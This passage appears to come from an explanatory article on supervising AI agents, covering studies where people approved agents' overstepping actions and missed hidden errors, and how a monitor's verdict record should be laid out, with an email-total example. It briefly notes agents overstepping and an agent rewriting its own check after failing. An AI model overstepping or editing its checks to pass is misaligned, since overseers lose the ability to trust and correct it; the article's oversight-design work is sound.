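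They also summarize an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped. Rules that some participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of these actions than approving each action or having a model review it. Asking people to write the conditions themselves therefore doesn't guarantee better oversight.

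A real failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

These results are a reason to interrupt people rarely. The office could ask for approval before an email leaves the company and list reversible problems, such as a misplaced file, for review at the end of the day. Each alert should contain enough information for the reader to judge it without opening the trace.

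### What a useful record holds

A bare "violated" doesn't tell the reader whether the agent or the check is at fault. This record covers the email that gave the total as $12,480.50, which `total_emailed` wrongly rejects:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The sent mail contains a message to dana@example.com that includes the figure in `total.txt` |
| Author and version | The planning model wrote version 1 at 9:02 on August 3, 2026, before the agent started. Priya in accounts approved it at 9:10 |
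| Evidence read | `total.txt` contains 12480.5. The sent mail has one message to Dana, with the text "The July total is $12,480.50" |
| Verdict | Violated |
| Time | The monitor read both sources at 9:42 and returned its verdict at 9:42 |
| Override | Priya accepted the result at 9:55 because the two figures are equal. She asked for a version that compares numbers instead of characters |

The evidence lets Priya settle the matter in a few seconds. If she saw only the verdict, she might tell the agent to try again, and Dana would get a second email. The entry should quote what the monitor read, because the file or mailbox may have changed by the time somebody looks.

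A check's author and version matter most when it passes. If the agent wrote version 2 right after version 1 failed, Priya should compare the two before she trusts the pass. The verdict can't reflect anything that happened after its recorded time, such as a change to `total.txt` at 9:50.

The override has to leave the original verdict in place, or anyone who later counts the monitor's errors will miss this false rejection. It should also separate accepting this email from changing the rule. Salerno and colleagues recommend a similar distinction for permission requests, between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If Priya only accepts the email, the same check should run next month, but if she has to override it every month, somebody should fix the check.
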